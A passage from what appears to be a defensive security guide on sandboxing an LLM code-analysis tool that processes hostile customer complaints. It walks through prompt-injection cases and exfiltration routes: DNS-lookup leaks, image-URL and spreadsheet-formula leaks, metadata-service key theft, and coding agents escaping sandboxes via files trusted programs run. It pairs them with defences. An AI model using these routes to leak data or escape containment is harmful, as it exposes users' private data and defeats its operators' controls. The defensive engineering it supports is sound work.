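Preinstalled libraries are the usual substitute. The operator starts every sandbox from an image (a ready-made copy of the file system) with a tested set of packages. The set needs regular updates and won't cover every request. If an employee needs a statistical method the image lacks, the model must write it from scratch or she must wait for a new image. For the insurer's tables and charts, pandas and Matplotlib would probably cover nearly every question.

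Another option is to install packages first and then disconnect the sandbox from the network. Vercel lets a developer change the network policy of a running sandbox, so trusted setup code can download libraries before the model's code starts. The setup should finish before the complaints enter the sandbox. The developer should also write the package list, because a model that has read the complaints may list packages an attacker chose.

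Tuttle also suggests opening network access briefly at the end to send out results. This is risky when the input is hostile, because a background process, like the one Park describes in ChatGPT's sandbox, could wait for the connection to open. It is safer to keep the sandbox disconnected and have the application collect the finished chart from the output folder.

The application can handle cloud storage in a similar way. It reads the complaints file from storage with its own credentials and copies it into the sandbox before starting the model's program. The program therefore needs no lookups, connection to S3 or credentials. The application should choose the file based on the employee's request, because a program that could get any file by name would regain much of the access the sandbox removed.

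Copying data into the sandbox works well for 2,000 complaints, which take up a few megabytes. It is slow for hundreds of gigabytes, and a sandbox with a 5 GiB disk, like Anthropic's, couldn't hold them. A database outside the sandbox could first select the rows and columns needed for the question, or the host could attach a read-only disk. Copies also go out of date, which matters for an analysis of live prices but not for a monthly complaint count.

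If a program has to read from storage as it runs, the operator can give it a private connection to one bucket and allow lookups only for that bucket's name. The insurer should own the bucket. A hijacked program might still hide data in the names of the files it requests, but those requests would end up in the insurer's logs, where the person who wrote the complaint can't read them.

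## Limits on files, credentials, time and memory

A program with no network connection can still overwrite the insurer's complaints, leave something behind for the next run or use up the machine's memory. If it escapes the sandbox, the damage depends on which files and credentials it could reach. Operators control most of this through ordinary settings that take little effort to apply but are easy to get wrong.

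### Files the program can read and change

The program that counts late payments needs two folders. One holds the complaints, and the program can read it but not write to it. The other is a scratch directory, which starts empty and is where the program puts temporary files and the finished chart.

Making the input read-only prevents accidents as well as attacks. A model that repairs a date column might save the new table over the original. If its program dropped the rows it couldn't parse, later counts would be too low, and users might not know why. With a read-only input, the write fails and the model can choose another file name. The host has to enforce the rule, because a program with administrator rights inside the sandbox can change a file's permissions but can't write to a disk the host has attached as read-only.

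Hosted tools usually work on a copy of the user's file, so the program can't change the original, but the copy can still change between questions. Google Cloud's *Code Execution troubleshooting* explains that code runs in the same folder as the user's files and can't access other folders. Because that folder holds both input and output, a badly written program may be able to overwrite its own input. An application can guard against this by supplying a fresh copy before each run.

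Anthropic gives each command a new, empty output folder, so a chart left over from an earlier question can't pass for the new one.

The sandbox should not contain any folders from the host. Some tools share a host folder and check that every path the program uses lies inside it. These checks are fragile because a path that looks permitted can lead outside the folder through a link, a file system entry that points to a file somewhere else. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in Claude Code, with a severity of 7.7 out of 10. An attacker could use links to overwrite files in the user's home directory, and so run code outside the sandbox. Links can't be used to reach the host's files if those files are absent from the sandbox.

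### The shared disk in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works on files on a user's computer, ran its agent inside a virtual machine and was supposed to let it reach only the folders the user had granted, according to 9to5Mac. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reported that researchers at Accomplish AI had defeated both protections on a Mac.

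Claude Cowork gave its virtual machine read and write access to the Mac's entire file system. Only the virtual machine's administrator account could see those files, and Claude worked from an ordinary account behind a system call filter. But a recently disclosed flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel let an ordinary account gain administrator rights. The agent could then read and write files across the Mac with the logged-in user's permissions, without a permission prompt. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* notes that the exposed files included cloud credentials and SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

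The researchers used a guest kernel bug to reach the Mac's files, without needing a flaw in the virtualization software. Such a bug normally gives an attacker control of only the guest, but Cowork had already shared the Mac's files with the guest. If Cowork had shared only the folder the user connected, the same bug would have exposed only that folder.

Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argues that patching this bug solves little, since similar bugs appear regularly in Linux and a working exploit can appear within hours. He is right about the design, though patching quickly still shortens the time an attacker has. The researchers typed the instruction themselves, so the demonstration doesn't measure how often a hostile document could get Claude to do the same.

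According to the researchers, about 500,000 people ran Cowork locally on a Mac. Anthropic classed their report as informative and issued no fix. The latest version runs sessions in the cloud by default, where the agent can't reach the Mac's disk. Users who choose to run it locally are still exposed.

### State that outlives a run

Keeping a sandbox alive between questions saves time because the program doesn't have to reload a large file. Google's *Agent Runtime Code Execution tool for ADK* preserves variables, imported modules and files between calls within a session. Google strongly recommends its sample instructions, which tell the model that it never needs to reload a file or re-import a library.

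Reusing the same Python process between questions is efficient, but any damage to the data carries over. Suppose the injected instruction in the hostile complaint leads the model to write a program that deletes every complaint about a certain product from the table in memory. The employee's next five questions will all use the altered table, even if the model has stopped following the instruction. Reloading 2,000 rows takes a fraction of a second, so the insurer can start each question in a fresh Python process with a fresh copy of the file and almost no delay. For a table that takes ten minutes to load, the developer might accept the risk, or save a clean snapshot and return to it.

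Sharing a sandbox between users is worse. A provider separates its customers from one another, but all of the insurer's staff use the tool through the same application, so the provider treats them as a single customer. Anthropic restricts a container to one workspace, a division of a customer's account. Within that workspace, the application continues an earlier session by sending back its identifier, and Google Cloud's sandboxes work similarly, using the sandbox's name. If a developer uses one identifier for everybody, a colleague in personnel could upload a salary file to the sandbox that held the complaints, and a process that the hostile complaint left running could read the file. The application should keep a separate sandbox for each conversation and check that whoever continues a conversation is the person who started it.

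The stated periods before deletion don't all count from the same moment. At OpenAI, a container expires after 20 idle minutes, and any operation on it, even looking it up or adding a file, restarts the count. Google Cloud's *Code Execution* keeps a sandbox for up to 14 days, a period the developer can change, and each run restarts it, according to Google Cloud's *Code Execution quickstart*. A sandbox in regular use on either service can therefore last much longer than the stated period. Anthropic's 30 days run from the container's creation. Anthropic saves an idle container's state after about five minutes and restores it when a request with the right identifier arrives.

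Files may outlast the sandbox that made them. Anthropic keeps files that a program returns through its Files API until someone deletes them. If the insurer has promised to erase complaint data after a month, it has to delete the charts and tables separately.

Deleting the sandbox when the conversation ends is better than waiting for it to expire. OpenAI advises developers to treat containers as temporary and to keep anything they need on their own systems.

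### How a cloud machine gets its keys

A program on a rented cloud machine often has to prove its identity to the provider's other services, for example to read a file from storage. Cloud providers offer a metadata service so that developers don't have to put a permanent key on each machine, since such keys tend to end up in backups and copied code. The customer attaches a role, a named set of permissions, to the machine. A program on the machine then requests temporary keys for the role from an internal address that only that machine can reach.

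Any program on the machine can do this, including one a model has just written. The arrangement suits a server that runs only its owner's software, but in an analysis sandbox it gives untrusted code the same identity as the developer's code.

Unit 42 found such a service in AgentCore's microVMs, and it returned the role's keys in response to a single plain request. A newer version of the service requires a program to first obtain a session token through a different type of request and then present it to get the keys. This defends against server-side request forgery, because the outsider usually can't control the type of request the server sends or add a token to it.

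The missing token mattered more in AgentCore's Runtime than in its Code Interpreter. The Runtime hosts the agent's own logic and isn't meant to run arbitrary code. If the insurer's `fetch_url` tool ran there and accepted any address, an injected instruction could have pointed it at the metadata service, and the tool would have returned the agent's keys. In the Code Interpreter, a hijacked program can request a token and use it to get the keys, so requiring one would barely slow an attack. Unit 42 therefore treats the missing token as a vulnerability in the Runtime but as a convenience for attackers in the Code Interpreter.

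AWS changed the service on 14 February 2026, about three months after Unit 42's report. All newly deployed agents now require the token, and customers can switch off the old version on existing agents. Tools also require the token in accounts that had never used these microVMs. In other accounts, the Code Interpreter accepts both versions by default.

Google Cloud's *Introducing Code Execution* describes a simpler arrangement, in which code in the sandbox has no access to the metadata service. If the description is accurate, this protects the sandbox better than a token can. A buyer can check the description by running a short test program.

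### What the default role allowed

What an attacker can do with stolen keys depends on the role they belong to. The default role that BeyondTrust examined came from AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore. It could read every storage bucket in the account and had full access to DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, and to every secret in Secrets Manager, where companies keep passwords and keys for other systems.

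Convenience explains much of this. AWS presents automatic role creation as "Instant Setup", in which one command creates everything the agent needs. BeyondTrust found the same role in other open-source examples, which developers presumably copied. AgentCore also accepts one kind of role for three components, the Code Interpreter, the Runtime and the Gateway. A gateway may need to read a secret, and a developer who reuses its role for the interpreter gives that permission to whatever code the model writes.

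In a second investigation, Unit 42 found that the permissions also let someone who compromised one agent read other agents' memories, copy their software images and run code in every code interpreter in the account. If the insurer also had an agent that paid claims, a hijacked complaints assistant might use that agent's interpreter, with whatever extra permissions it had. Separate microVMs don't prevent this, because the request arrives through Amazon's management interface with valid credentials.

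According to AppSec Labs' *There is no safe starter kit*, AWS responded by stating in its documentation that the defaults are for development and testing only. This is fair warning to people who read it, but a prototype with the default role works just as well after it goes live, so nothing forces the team to replace the role. Misuse may also go unrecorded, because Amazon's audit log doesn't record calls to a code interpreter unless the customer turns on that logging and pays for it, according to Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore*.

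### Giving the code data instead of keys

An analysis program rarely needs credentials. If the application copies the complaints into the sandbox, as it would when the sandbox has no network, the sandbox can have no role, or a role with no permissions.

Giving the program the complaints themselves is safer than giving it a key, even one that opens only the complaints file. The program can leak the complaints in either case, but a thief who gets the key can often use it from another computer, beyond the sandbox's network filter and time limit, until it expires. The thief can then also read any complaints the insurer adds to the file in the meantime. Limited keys are also hard to get right, because permission rules are complicated and a developer whose program fails for lack of a permission will be tempted to grant a broad one.

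Some jobs need direct access to storage because the data is too large to copy. The log-upload link that Unit 42 found in Amazon's sandbox is a good model for these jobs. It contained its own authorisation, but only for writing to one location, so the researchers could do little with it. An application can create similar links that let a program read a single file for a few minutes.

A helper outside the sandbox can hold the database password and run queries for the sandboxed program. The helper should offer only fixed operations, such as returning complaints for a given month. If the helper runs any query it receives, a hijacked program can do anything the password allows without ever seeing the password.

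Credentials can also get into a sandbox by accident. A program normally inherits the environment variables of the program that started it, so an application that starts Python on its own server may pass on the API key it uses to call the language model. Developers can avoid this by starting Python with an empty environment and adding only the variables it needs. They should also check the sandbox's image, since a key used while building it may remain there.

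### Time, memory and output

A time limit can count elapsed time or processor time, which is the time processors spend working on the program. A program that waits ten minutes for a new file to appear uses almost no processor time, while one that keeps four processors busy for one minute uses four minutes of processor time.

An analysis sandbox needs a limit on elapsed time because hostile programs often wait for commands or for the next upload. A limit on processor time protects the machine's other users. If the sandbox has only one processor, as Anthropic's does, processor time can't exceed elapsed time, so the limit on elapsed time also limits processor time.

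Limits on a single run don't cap the total resources used for an answer, because a model can run code more than once. In Google's *Code execution* tool for the Gemini API, a run can last 30 seconds, and the model can regenerate its code up to five times after an error, so six runs could take three minutes in total. An application that manages its own sandbox should therefore also cap the number of runs per question.

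A memory limit should apply to the sandbox as a whole, since a program can get around a per-process limit by starting more processes. Pandas often needs several times a file's size in memory, so a 500 MB file may well fail in OpenAI's default 1 GB container. When a program exceeds its limit, Linux usually kills it without much explanation, so the model may try the same thing again. Telling the model about limits in advance helps. The latest version of Anthropic's tool informs Claude of a 90-second limit so that Claude can divide long jobs into parts.

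The number of processes needs its own limit. A program that keeps starting copies of itself can make a machine unusable even if each copy uses little memory. The limit has to be higher than one, because statistical libraries start several processes to divide up their work.

Disk limits protect against files that expand when a program opens them. An Excel workbook is a compressed archive, and an attacker can build a small one that expands to many gigabytes. It would pass an upload size limit, but it would fill Anthropic's 5 GiB disk and the program would stop.

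Limits on printed output protect the model and the budget. If a program prints all 2,000 complaints, including the hostile one, several megabytes of text could go into the model's context. Google charges for the printed results as tokens, and Anthropic's tool returns an error when a command's output is too large. Running time is cheap by comparison. Anthropic charges $0.05 an hour for each container once an organisation has used its 1,550 free hours in a month, so a program stuck in a loop for a day would cost $1.20.

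| Tool | Memory | Time for one run | Disk or file size | How long state lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Code Interpreter | 1 GB by default, or 4, 16 or 64 GB | Not stated | Not stated | Until 20 minutes pass without use |
| Anthropic, code execution | 5 GiB | 90 seconds for each block of Python in a persistent session; limit for a whole call not stated | 5 GiB disk | 30 days from creation |
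| Google, Gemini API | Not stated | 30 seconds | Input must fit in the model's token window | Not stated |
| Google Cloud, agent sandbox | Chosen by the developer | 300 seconds | 100 MB of files per request or response | Up to 14 days, adjustable; each run restarts the period |

A limit may exist even where the provider doesn't publish one, but developers can't plan around it. The insurer's file would fit easily in any of these sandboxes. If the Gemini API's input limit means that a file has to fit in the model's token window, the model probably receives the file's text along with the question. The hostile complaint would then enter the context even if no program printed it.

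### Processes that keep running, and clocks

A time limit on a call may not stop every process the call started. The main program can launch a second process and finish within the limit while the second keeps running. The link-replacing process that Park described in ChatGPT's sandbox works this way.

When a call ends, the operator can stop every process that belongs to it. A tool that keeps a Python session open can't stop them all, because the session is a process that has to survive between calls. It can freeze the whole sandbox until the next call, but any hostile process will then resume, and the only reliable way to get rid of it is to destroy the sandbox.

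Some attacks, such as the side channel through shared library files, depend on measuring timing differences that may be well under a millisecond. An operator can make these measurements harder by giving programs a clock that advances in steps of several milliseconds, which is still precise enough for an analysis of monthly complaints.

Coarse clocks are a weak defence on their own. An attacker can average thousands of repeated measurements, or time events with a second thread that counts continuously. In an ordinary virtual machine, a program can usually also read a precise counter directly from the processor. Coarse clocks work best in a small language or a WebAssembly runtime, where the developer supplies the program's only clock. Elsewhere, keeping each customer's files and processors separate is more effective.

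### What a time limit does not stop

A time limit also restricts how much data a program can send out through a slow channel. Suppose the sandbox blocks connections but allows name lookups, as Amazon's did until April 2026. BeyondTrust's demonstration put up to 60 characters of data into each lookup. Its encoding, base64, uses four characters for every three bytes, so one lookup carried up to 45 bytes. The total a program can send is

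bytes per lookup × lookups per second × seconds.

At an assumed 50 lookups a second, a program could make 3,000 lookups within a 60-second limit, enough to send 135 kB. Sending a 1 MB file would take about 22,200 lookups and nearly seven and a half minutes. The insurer's complaints file is larger than 1 MB, so the limit would stop a program from sending all of it in one run.

A time limit would not protect the most sensitive data. The names of 2,000 customers, at 15 bytes each, come to 30 kB and could be sent out in under 14 seconds. At 50 lookups per second, a 40-character secret key fits in a single lookup and takes a fiftieth of a second. Temporary keys from a metadata service come with a longer session token, but even 1,000 extra characters would need only 23 more lookups, or about half a second. Any time limit long enough for pandas to load would also be long enough to leak either kind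 of key.

The calculation also assumes that the program stops at the time limit. A background process that keeps running for 20 minutes could send 2.7 MB at the same rate, and six runs of 30 seconds could send 405 kB in total. Limiting the number of lookups per second would reduce these totals in proportion, but sending the 40-character key would still take only one lookup.

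## What leaves the sandbox as output

A sandbox with no network connection and no credentials still has to return an answer. The insurer's sandbox returns a table, a chart and whatever the program printed. Each of these can carry a stranger's text to a recipient that can do more than the sandboxed program could. The model can call other tools, the employee's browser can reach the internet, and software on her computer can read her files.

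An application should therefore treat output as untrusted whenever any input was. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) formalizes this rule in a system called FIDES, which labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. A tool's result is untrusted if the tool read any untrusted data, or if untrusted text influenced the model's decision to call the tool or the arguments it passed. The second condition is easy to overlook with an analysis tool. Suppose the model reads the hostile complaint and then writes a program that reads only the insurer's own price list. The program's output is still untrusted, even though the price list is trusted, because the complaint may have influenced the code.

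The rule is often stricter than necessary. For example, a program that reads 2,000 complaints may print only the number 2,000. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that nobody can yet reliably trace which inputs shaped a model's output, so a developer has to assume that all of them did. Security engineers allow exceptions through endorsement, which means treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. A number that the application has checked is a good candidate for endorsement, unlike a paragraph of prose.

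### Printed text and error messages

An ordinary program's error messages contain only what its author wrote in advance, but a hijacked program can compose its output after it has seen the data, perhaps as an error message that recommends a next step. Descope's *MCP tool poisoning* warns that a tool's errors and helpful-looking advice can both hide instructions to the model. In *Poison everywhere*, Kosman (2025) objected that earlier research on malicious tools focused too narrowly on the tools' descriptions. Both discuss tools that an attacker supplies, but a legitimate analysis tool can have much the same effect when it runs a program that an attacker influenced.

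The model can't ignore every instruction in a tool's output. *RAISED* (2026) points out that some are legitimate, such as a request to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. An error message that specifies a date format is another legitimate instruction, and a model that ignored it might never finish the insurer's count.

Warning a model about injected instructions does not reliably stop it from following them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) gives an example in which a tool returned a web page with hidden instructions and text that imitated the model's own reasoning. The agent had received an explicit warning about malicious injections, but it followed the instructions and leaked data. One example can't show how often this happens, but it is reason enough not to rely on a warning to prevent leaks.

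*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes a test for long text, such as an email that the user wants summarised. A model reads the text first, and if it responds by calling a tool, the system rejects the text or removes the parts that prompted the call. This works well for an email that should lead to no further action. In an analysis tool, the model often should respond to an error message by running code again, so the test would raise many false alarms. It would also miss an instruction that changes only the wording of the answer.

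### What the screen loads by itself

An application usually turns the model's answer into formatted text with links and images. To show an image stored elsewhere, the browser requests its address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that this request sends the whole address, which can contain other data besides the destination, and that websites commonly record it. If a hijacked model puts customers' names into an image's address, the names leave the company when the image loads. The sandbox's network settings can't prevent this, because the request comes from the employee's browser.

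*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a leak of this kind from a commercial assistant, in which the image loaded without the victim clicking anything. Links can also leak data in chat programs. According to research by PromptArmor, services such as Slack and Telegram fetch a preview of any link in a message, so data can leave as soon as an assistant posts its reply. *Takedown* (2025) found a similar weakness in a coding agent that draws diagrams from text. A diagram could include an outside image, which the agent loaded without asking the user.

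Restricting images to approved sites has the same problem as network allowlists. In one of the August 2025 cases Willison summarised, ChatGPT loaded images from a Microsoft domain where anyone can rent storage and read the access logs for that storage. Willison also describes a January 2026 flaw in the email program Superhuman. Its content security policy, which lists the sources the browser may load content from, allowed images from the domain that hosts Google Forms. A malicious email made Superhuman's assistant send text from dozens of other emails, some of them medical or legal, to an attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

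OpenAI's defence checks the data being sent as well as the destination. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, a mechanism that tries to detect when an address would carry information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that small leaks remain possible even with fixed addresses, because the choice of which ones to load can encode data. It also warns that a developer who doesn't know about the mechanism may release a feature without it.

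If strangers can read an assistant's answers, secrets can leak without the assistant contacting an outside server. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on bots that read bug reports, run commands and post the output on the same public page. Anthropic's bot disclosed secrets this way. Anthropic patched and paid for each finding, but in the final round Meged still recovered secrets without any connection to an attacker's server. If the insurer's assistant posted its answers where complainants could see them, a single ordinary sentence could reveal another customer's details.

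### Files the employee opens

Park, working for the security company Trend Micro, used a background process to replace links in Word and Excel documents. The substituted links become dangerous once someone opens the returned file. Park recommends validating data both when it enters the sandbox and when it leaves.

The application can prevent some of this damage by keeping the original upload outside the sandbox and returning that copy whenever the user wants the file unchanged. For an edited document, it can compare the links with those in the original and report any new ones. This would catch altered links but not altered figures, which are much harder to tell apart from legitimate edits.

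Spreadsheets add a risk because some formulas contact a server when the program calculates them. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes a user who asked an assistant to compare a confidential financial model with imported industry statistics. Hidden text in the statistics made the assistant insert a formula without asking for approval, and the formula sent the confidential figures to an outside server. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 19 February 2026, and Ramp fixed it on 16 March.

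PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes nearly the same attack on Claude for Excel. That product did ask for approval, but its prompt didn't show the formula, so the user couldn't judge it. Anthropic added a red warning that displays the full formula. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* adds that older protections against macros (small programs stored in a workbook) don't apply, because the dangerous content is ordinary text in a cell.

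Both assistants edited an open workbook, whereas an analysis tool returns a finished file, but the formula can work in either. It may not require a hijacked model, because some spreadsheet software treats any cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. A program that copies complaints unchanged into a workbook could therefore turn one of them into a working formula. The program should explicitly mark all customers' text as text.

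Interactive charts are often output as HTML files, which contain scripts. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Forever Security tested the built-in browsers of five coding assistants. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, one click on an HTML file in a project disguised as a financial report let the file read the rest of the disk. On the researchers' own machine, it collected keys and access tokens and sent them out. Codex and VS Code had no fix as of 29 October. An ordinary browser normally stops a local page from reading other files, but the page can still run scripts and send out any data it contains.

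### Files that other programs trust

Software may read a returned file before any person does. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, reported seven ways to escape the sandbox in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They work for Pillar Security, which sells software that monitors this kind of risk. A coding agent is normally allowed to write anywhere in the programmer's project folder, and other programs on the computer read that folder with the programmer's full permissions.

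| Product | Route across the boundary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The agent altered a copy of Python in the project, and an extension of the editor ran it | Fixed |
| Cursor | The agent disguised settings for Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, and another extension acted on them | Fixed |
| Cursor | The agent wrote a settings file containing commands, which ran outside the sandbox | Fixed |
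| Antigravity | The agent wrote a task file, and the host later ran the task | Severity lowered |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent sent requests to Docker, which runs outside the sandbox with high privileges | Fixed |
| Codex | A list of safe commands approved a Git command by name and ignored its arguments | Fixed, with a bounty |
| Antigravity | The sandbox's rules forbade particular operations and missed some | Severity lowered |

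Cohen and colleagues say that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load, scan or treat as safe, and did not have to break the sandbox directly. The first four findings fit this description exactly. Docker received requests instead of files, and the Codex flaw lay in an approval rule, but in both cases something trusted let the agent do more than the sandbox allowed. Only the last finding was a gap in the sandbox's own rules.

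Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because it considered the flaws hard to exploit. An attacker would need to deceive the developer or get them to trust a project that contained injected instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* and Punto Informatico's *Fuga dalla sandbox* both report that Google did not patch the flaws. Pillar replies that trusting a project is the everyday risk that coding agents create.

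Pillar has the stronger argument. Developers trust unfamiliar projects all the time, and Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security that an assistant is unusable otherwise, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Google has also fixed a related flaw in Antigravity that began with a malicious project too. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, researchers at the security company Wiz used file-system links to make agents write outside their permitted folder. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated that flaw critical or high. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, although Claude Code's approval prompt had not shown where the edit would actually go. Later versions of Claude Code follow the link to its real destination.

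Few of Pillar's routes would work unchanged against a hosted analysis tool. The tool's sandbox contains no code editor, shouldn't be able to contact Docker on the host, and returns results through one designated folder. But an analyst who uses a coding agent on a laptop to count complaints faces all of these risks, because the data folder is also a project folder.

Even a hosted tool's files can reach software that handles them unsafely. The insurer might have a program that makes previews of new files, or a nightly job that loads the latest results. If the nightly job reads pickles, a hijacked analysis can run code on the insurer's own server. Files can also compromise a later run in the same session. Python usually looks for libraries in a program's own folder first, so a file left there can be loaded in place of a library that the next program imports. Meged found a similar problem in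 Codex, where one stage of a job accepted files from an earlier stage as trusted context.

### Keeping screens and files inert

The simplest way to protect the screen is to display output in an inert form. *EchoLeak* recommends a content security policy that blocks scripts, forms and embedded pages, and a filter that reduces the model's formatting to links, emphasis and plain images. It also recommends removing the part of a link that usually carries data. An analysis tool can go further and load images only from its own storage, since the only images it needs are charts produced in its sandbox.

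A PNG chart is a grid of pixels and contains no scripts, but the employee can't zoom in or point at a bar to see its value. If she needs that, the sandbox can return the monthly figures and let trusted code in the application draw an interactive chart, but the model can then no longer design unusual charts. OpenAI instead runs interactive content from ChatGPT's Canvas and Apps features in a separate sandbox. That sandbox asks the user for consent when it detects unexpected communication, so the protection depends partly on her judgement.

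Workbooks can be limited to values, with no formulas or links to outside sources. The employee then can't see how a total was calculated or change an assumption and watch the result update, which an accountant would find a serious loss. A reasonable compromise is to permit a short list of arithmetic formulas and reject every function that can contact a server.

Nothing should run from the output folder. Linux can block programs stored in a particular folder from starting, but Python can still read a script from there and run it. The application therefore also has to control where files go next. It can copy out only the types it expects, such as PNG and CSV, assign its own filenames, and store the files where no program looks for settings, tasks or libraries. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends that coding agents have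 no permission to write configuration files anywhere, because those files often control software outside the sandbox. That rule hinders programmers but barely affects an analyst who wants a table and a chart.

### Why a count is safer than a summary

Suppose the employee asks for a count of complaints about late payment and a summary of what those customers say. The count is a whole number between 0 and 2,000. The summary is free text, so it can contain a false claim, a link or an instruction to any model that reads it. A length limit keeps costs down but does little to stop harmful instructions, which can fit in a single sentence.

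*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence based on this difference. One model reads the untrusted text but can't act. It may pass only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to a second model, which can act. The defence also limits the length of lists, because a long list of numbers could spell out a message. The paper compares ordinary and protected agents on three tasks, using GPT-4o for the first two and GPT-5.2 for the third.

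| Task | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, protected agent | Successful attacks, ordinary agent | Successful attacks, protected agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling a meeting | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing a software bug | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the attacker's words never reached the model that acted. A product review or a proposed meeting time can be reduced to a few fixed values without hurting performance, but a bug report can't, and the protected agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. Designing the values for the bug-fixing agent took considerable trial and error, and every application needs at least two models.

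Counting late-payment complaints is more like scoring reviews than fixing bugs, because the insurer can have a model judge each complaint separately. If the model has no tools and answers only yes or no, a hostile complaint can change the count by at most one. If a single model read all the complaints together and reported a total, the same complaint might get it to report any number. Someone who submits 50 complaints can still shift the count by 50, so the insurer should also look for duplicates and sudden bursts.

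The application has to check output types outside the sandbox, because a hijacked program can print anything. For this question, it would accept one whole number in the permitted range and discard everything else. It has to treat error messages the same way, because a program can set their wording.

The employee can still have her summary. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a design in which a model without tools processes the untrusted text, and the main model refers to the result only by name, without seeing its contents. The application then inserts the summary into the finished answer as plain text. An injected instruction in the summary can't reach the main model, but the summary may still be wrong or misleading, so the application should label it as a summary of customers' text. The main model also can't use the summary to answer a follow-up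 question.

Correct types don't guarantee true values. Jacob and colleagues state that their method doesn't prevent deception, and closing the network doesn't prevent it either. OpenAI says that in Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests, an injection in an uploaded file could still affect a response's accuracy (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### How much a number can carry

A value chosen from n possibilities can carry at most log₂ n bits of information. FIDES ranks types this way, with a true-or-false value at one bit and free text without any fixed limit. A count from 0 to 2,000 can carry just under 11 bits, less than two letters of ordinary text. A percentage rounded to a whole number carries less than seven bits.

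These small amounts add up. A 40-character secret key at six bits a character contains 240 bits, so 22 counts of this size could hold it. Computers usually store a decimal number in 64 bits, so four unrounded averages could hold the same key and might look like ordinary results. Rounding to the precision the employee needs removes most of that capacity and makes the table easier to read. The insurer can also limit how many figures an answer returns.

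Data hidden in the numbers helps an attacker only if the attacker can see them. The person who wrote the complaint learns nothing from a count that stays on the employee's screen, but could learn hidden data from a table that the insurer publishes every month if a hijacked program set its figures.

A FIDES policy may allow a true-or-false value from untrusted text to influence an important action, because the attacker controls only one bit. That exception is sensible when the value sorts a complaint into one of two folders, but one bit is enough to cause harm if the insurer automatically suspends a product when late-payment complaints pass 500. A competitor can then trigger the suspension by filling in enough forms.

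## Combining the sandbox with other tools

Sandboxed code that can only print numbers can still stop sales if a complaint count it prints can automatically suspend a product. Data can also leak indirectly. The model reads what the program prints and writes the next tool call, so if it can copy that output into a tool that reaches the internet, the sandbox effectively has a network connection, even if its microVM has no network device.

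This is a problem of composition, which is how tools behave together when one tool's output can become another's input. The insurer could test `run_python`, `search_files` and `fetch_url` separately, find that each works as documented, and still leak the complaints.

### Drawing the paths

A diagram makes these connections easier to find. Its nodes are the data sources, the tools, the destinations and the model's context. An edge runs from one node to another if content can pass that way, whether as a file, a printed line, a search query or part of a web address. Data is exposed if a path leads from it to an outsider and untrusted input can influence what is sent along that path.

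An attacker can extract data only if they can influence what the system does and there is a path for the data to reach them. A nightly backup to an outside contractor sends data out of the company, but a person who fills in the complaint form can't influence it. A hostile complaint can affect much of what happens inside a sandbox with no way out, but its author can't receive any of the data collected there. The diagram should include edges that content rarely uses, because an attacker can choose them.

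In most assistants, every tool's result goes into the model's context, and every tool's input comes from it. This means any tool's output can become another tool's input, which gives n × (n - 1) possible connections among n tools. Three tools have six connections, and ten tools have 90. Reviewing each tool separately does not cover any of these connections.

### The insurer's tools, one at a time

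Suppose `run_python` runs in a microVM without a network device or credentials, and the application displays its output in an inert form. With this tool alone, the complaints go to the program, the program's output goes to the model, and the model's answer goes to the employee's screen. The complaints file is both the private data and the untrusted input. An instruction injected into it can falsify the count but can't send the data to anyone except the employee.

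Adding `search_files` creates a path from the insurer's internal documents to the model, and from there into the sandbox. The hostile complaint can now influence what the model searches for, and might lead it to look up the highest settlement the insurer will accept, which has nothing to do with late payments. The documents also add more untrusted text, since some are letters from customers and suppliers. No outsider can see the results yet, unless the employee pastes part of the answer into a reply to a customer. A diagram of the software would not show that path.

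Adding `fetch_url` completes the path to the attacker. The tool can send data as well as read it, which a developer may overlook, because the model writes the address that each request sends to a web server. The model can now read the complaints in the sandbox's output, put them in an address and send them to a server that the attacker owns. It can send internal documents the same way, even if they never enter the sandbox. The server's reply also enters the model's context, so the attacker can use it to send further instructions that wouldn't have fitted in the complaint form.

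| Tools | New path | What a hostile complaint can do |
|---|---|---|
| `run_python` | Complaints → sandbox → model → employee | Falsify the count or the chart |
| with `search_files` | Internal documents → model → sandbox or employee | Also bring unrelated documents into the session |
| with `fetch_url` | Complaints or documents → model → web address → outsider | Also send both to its author |

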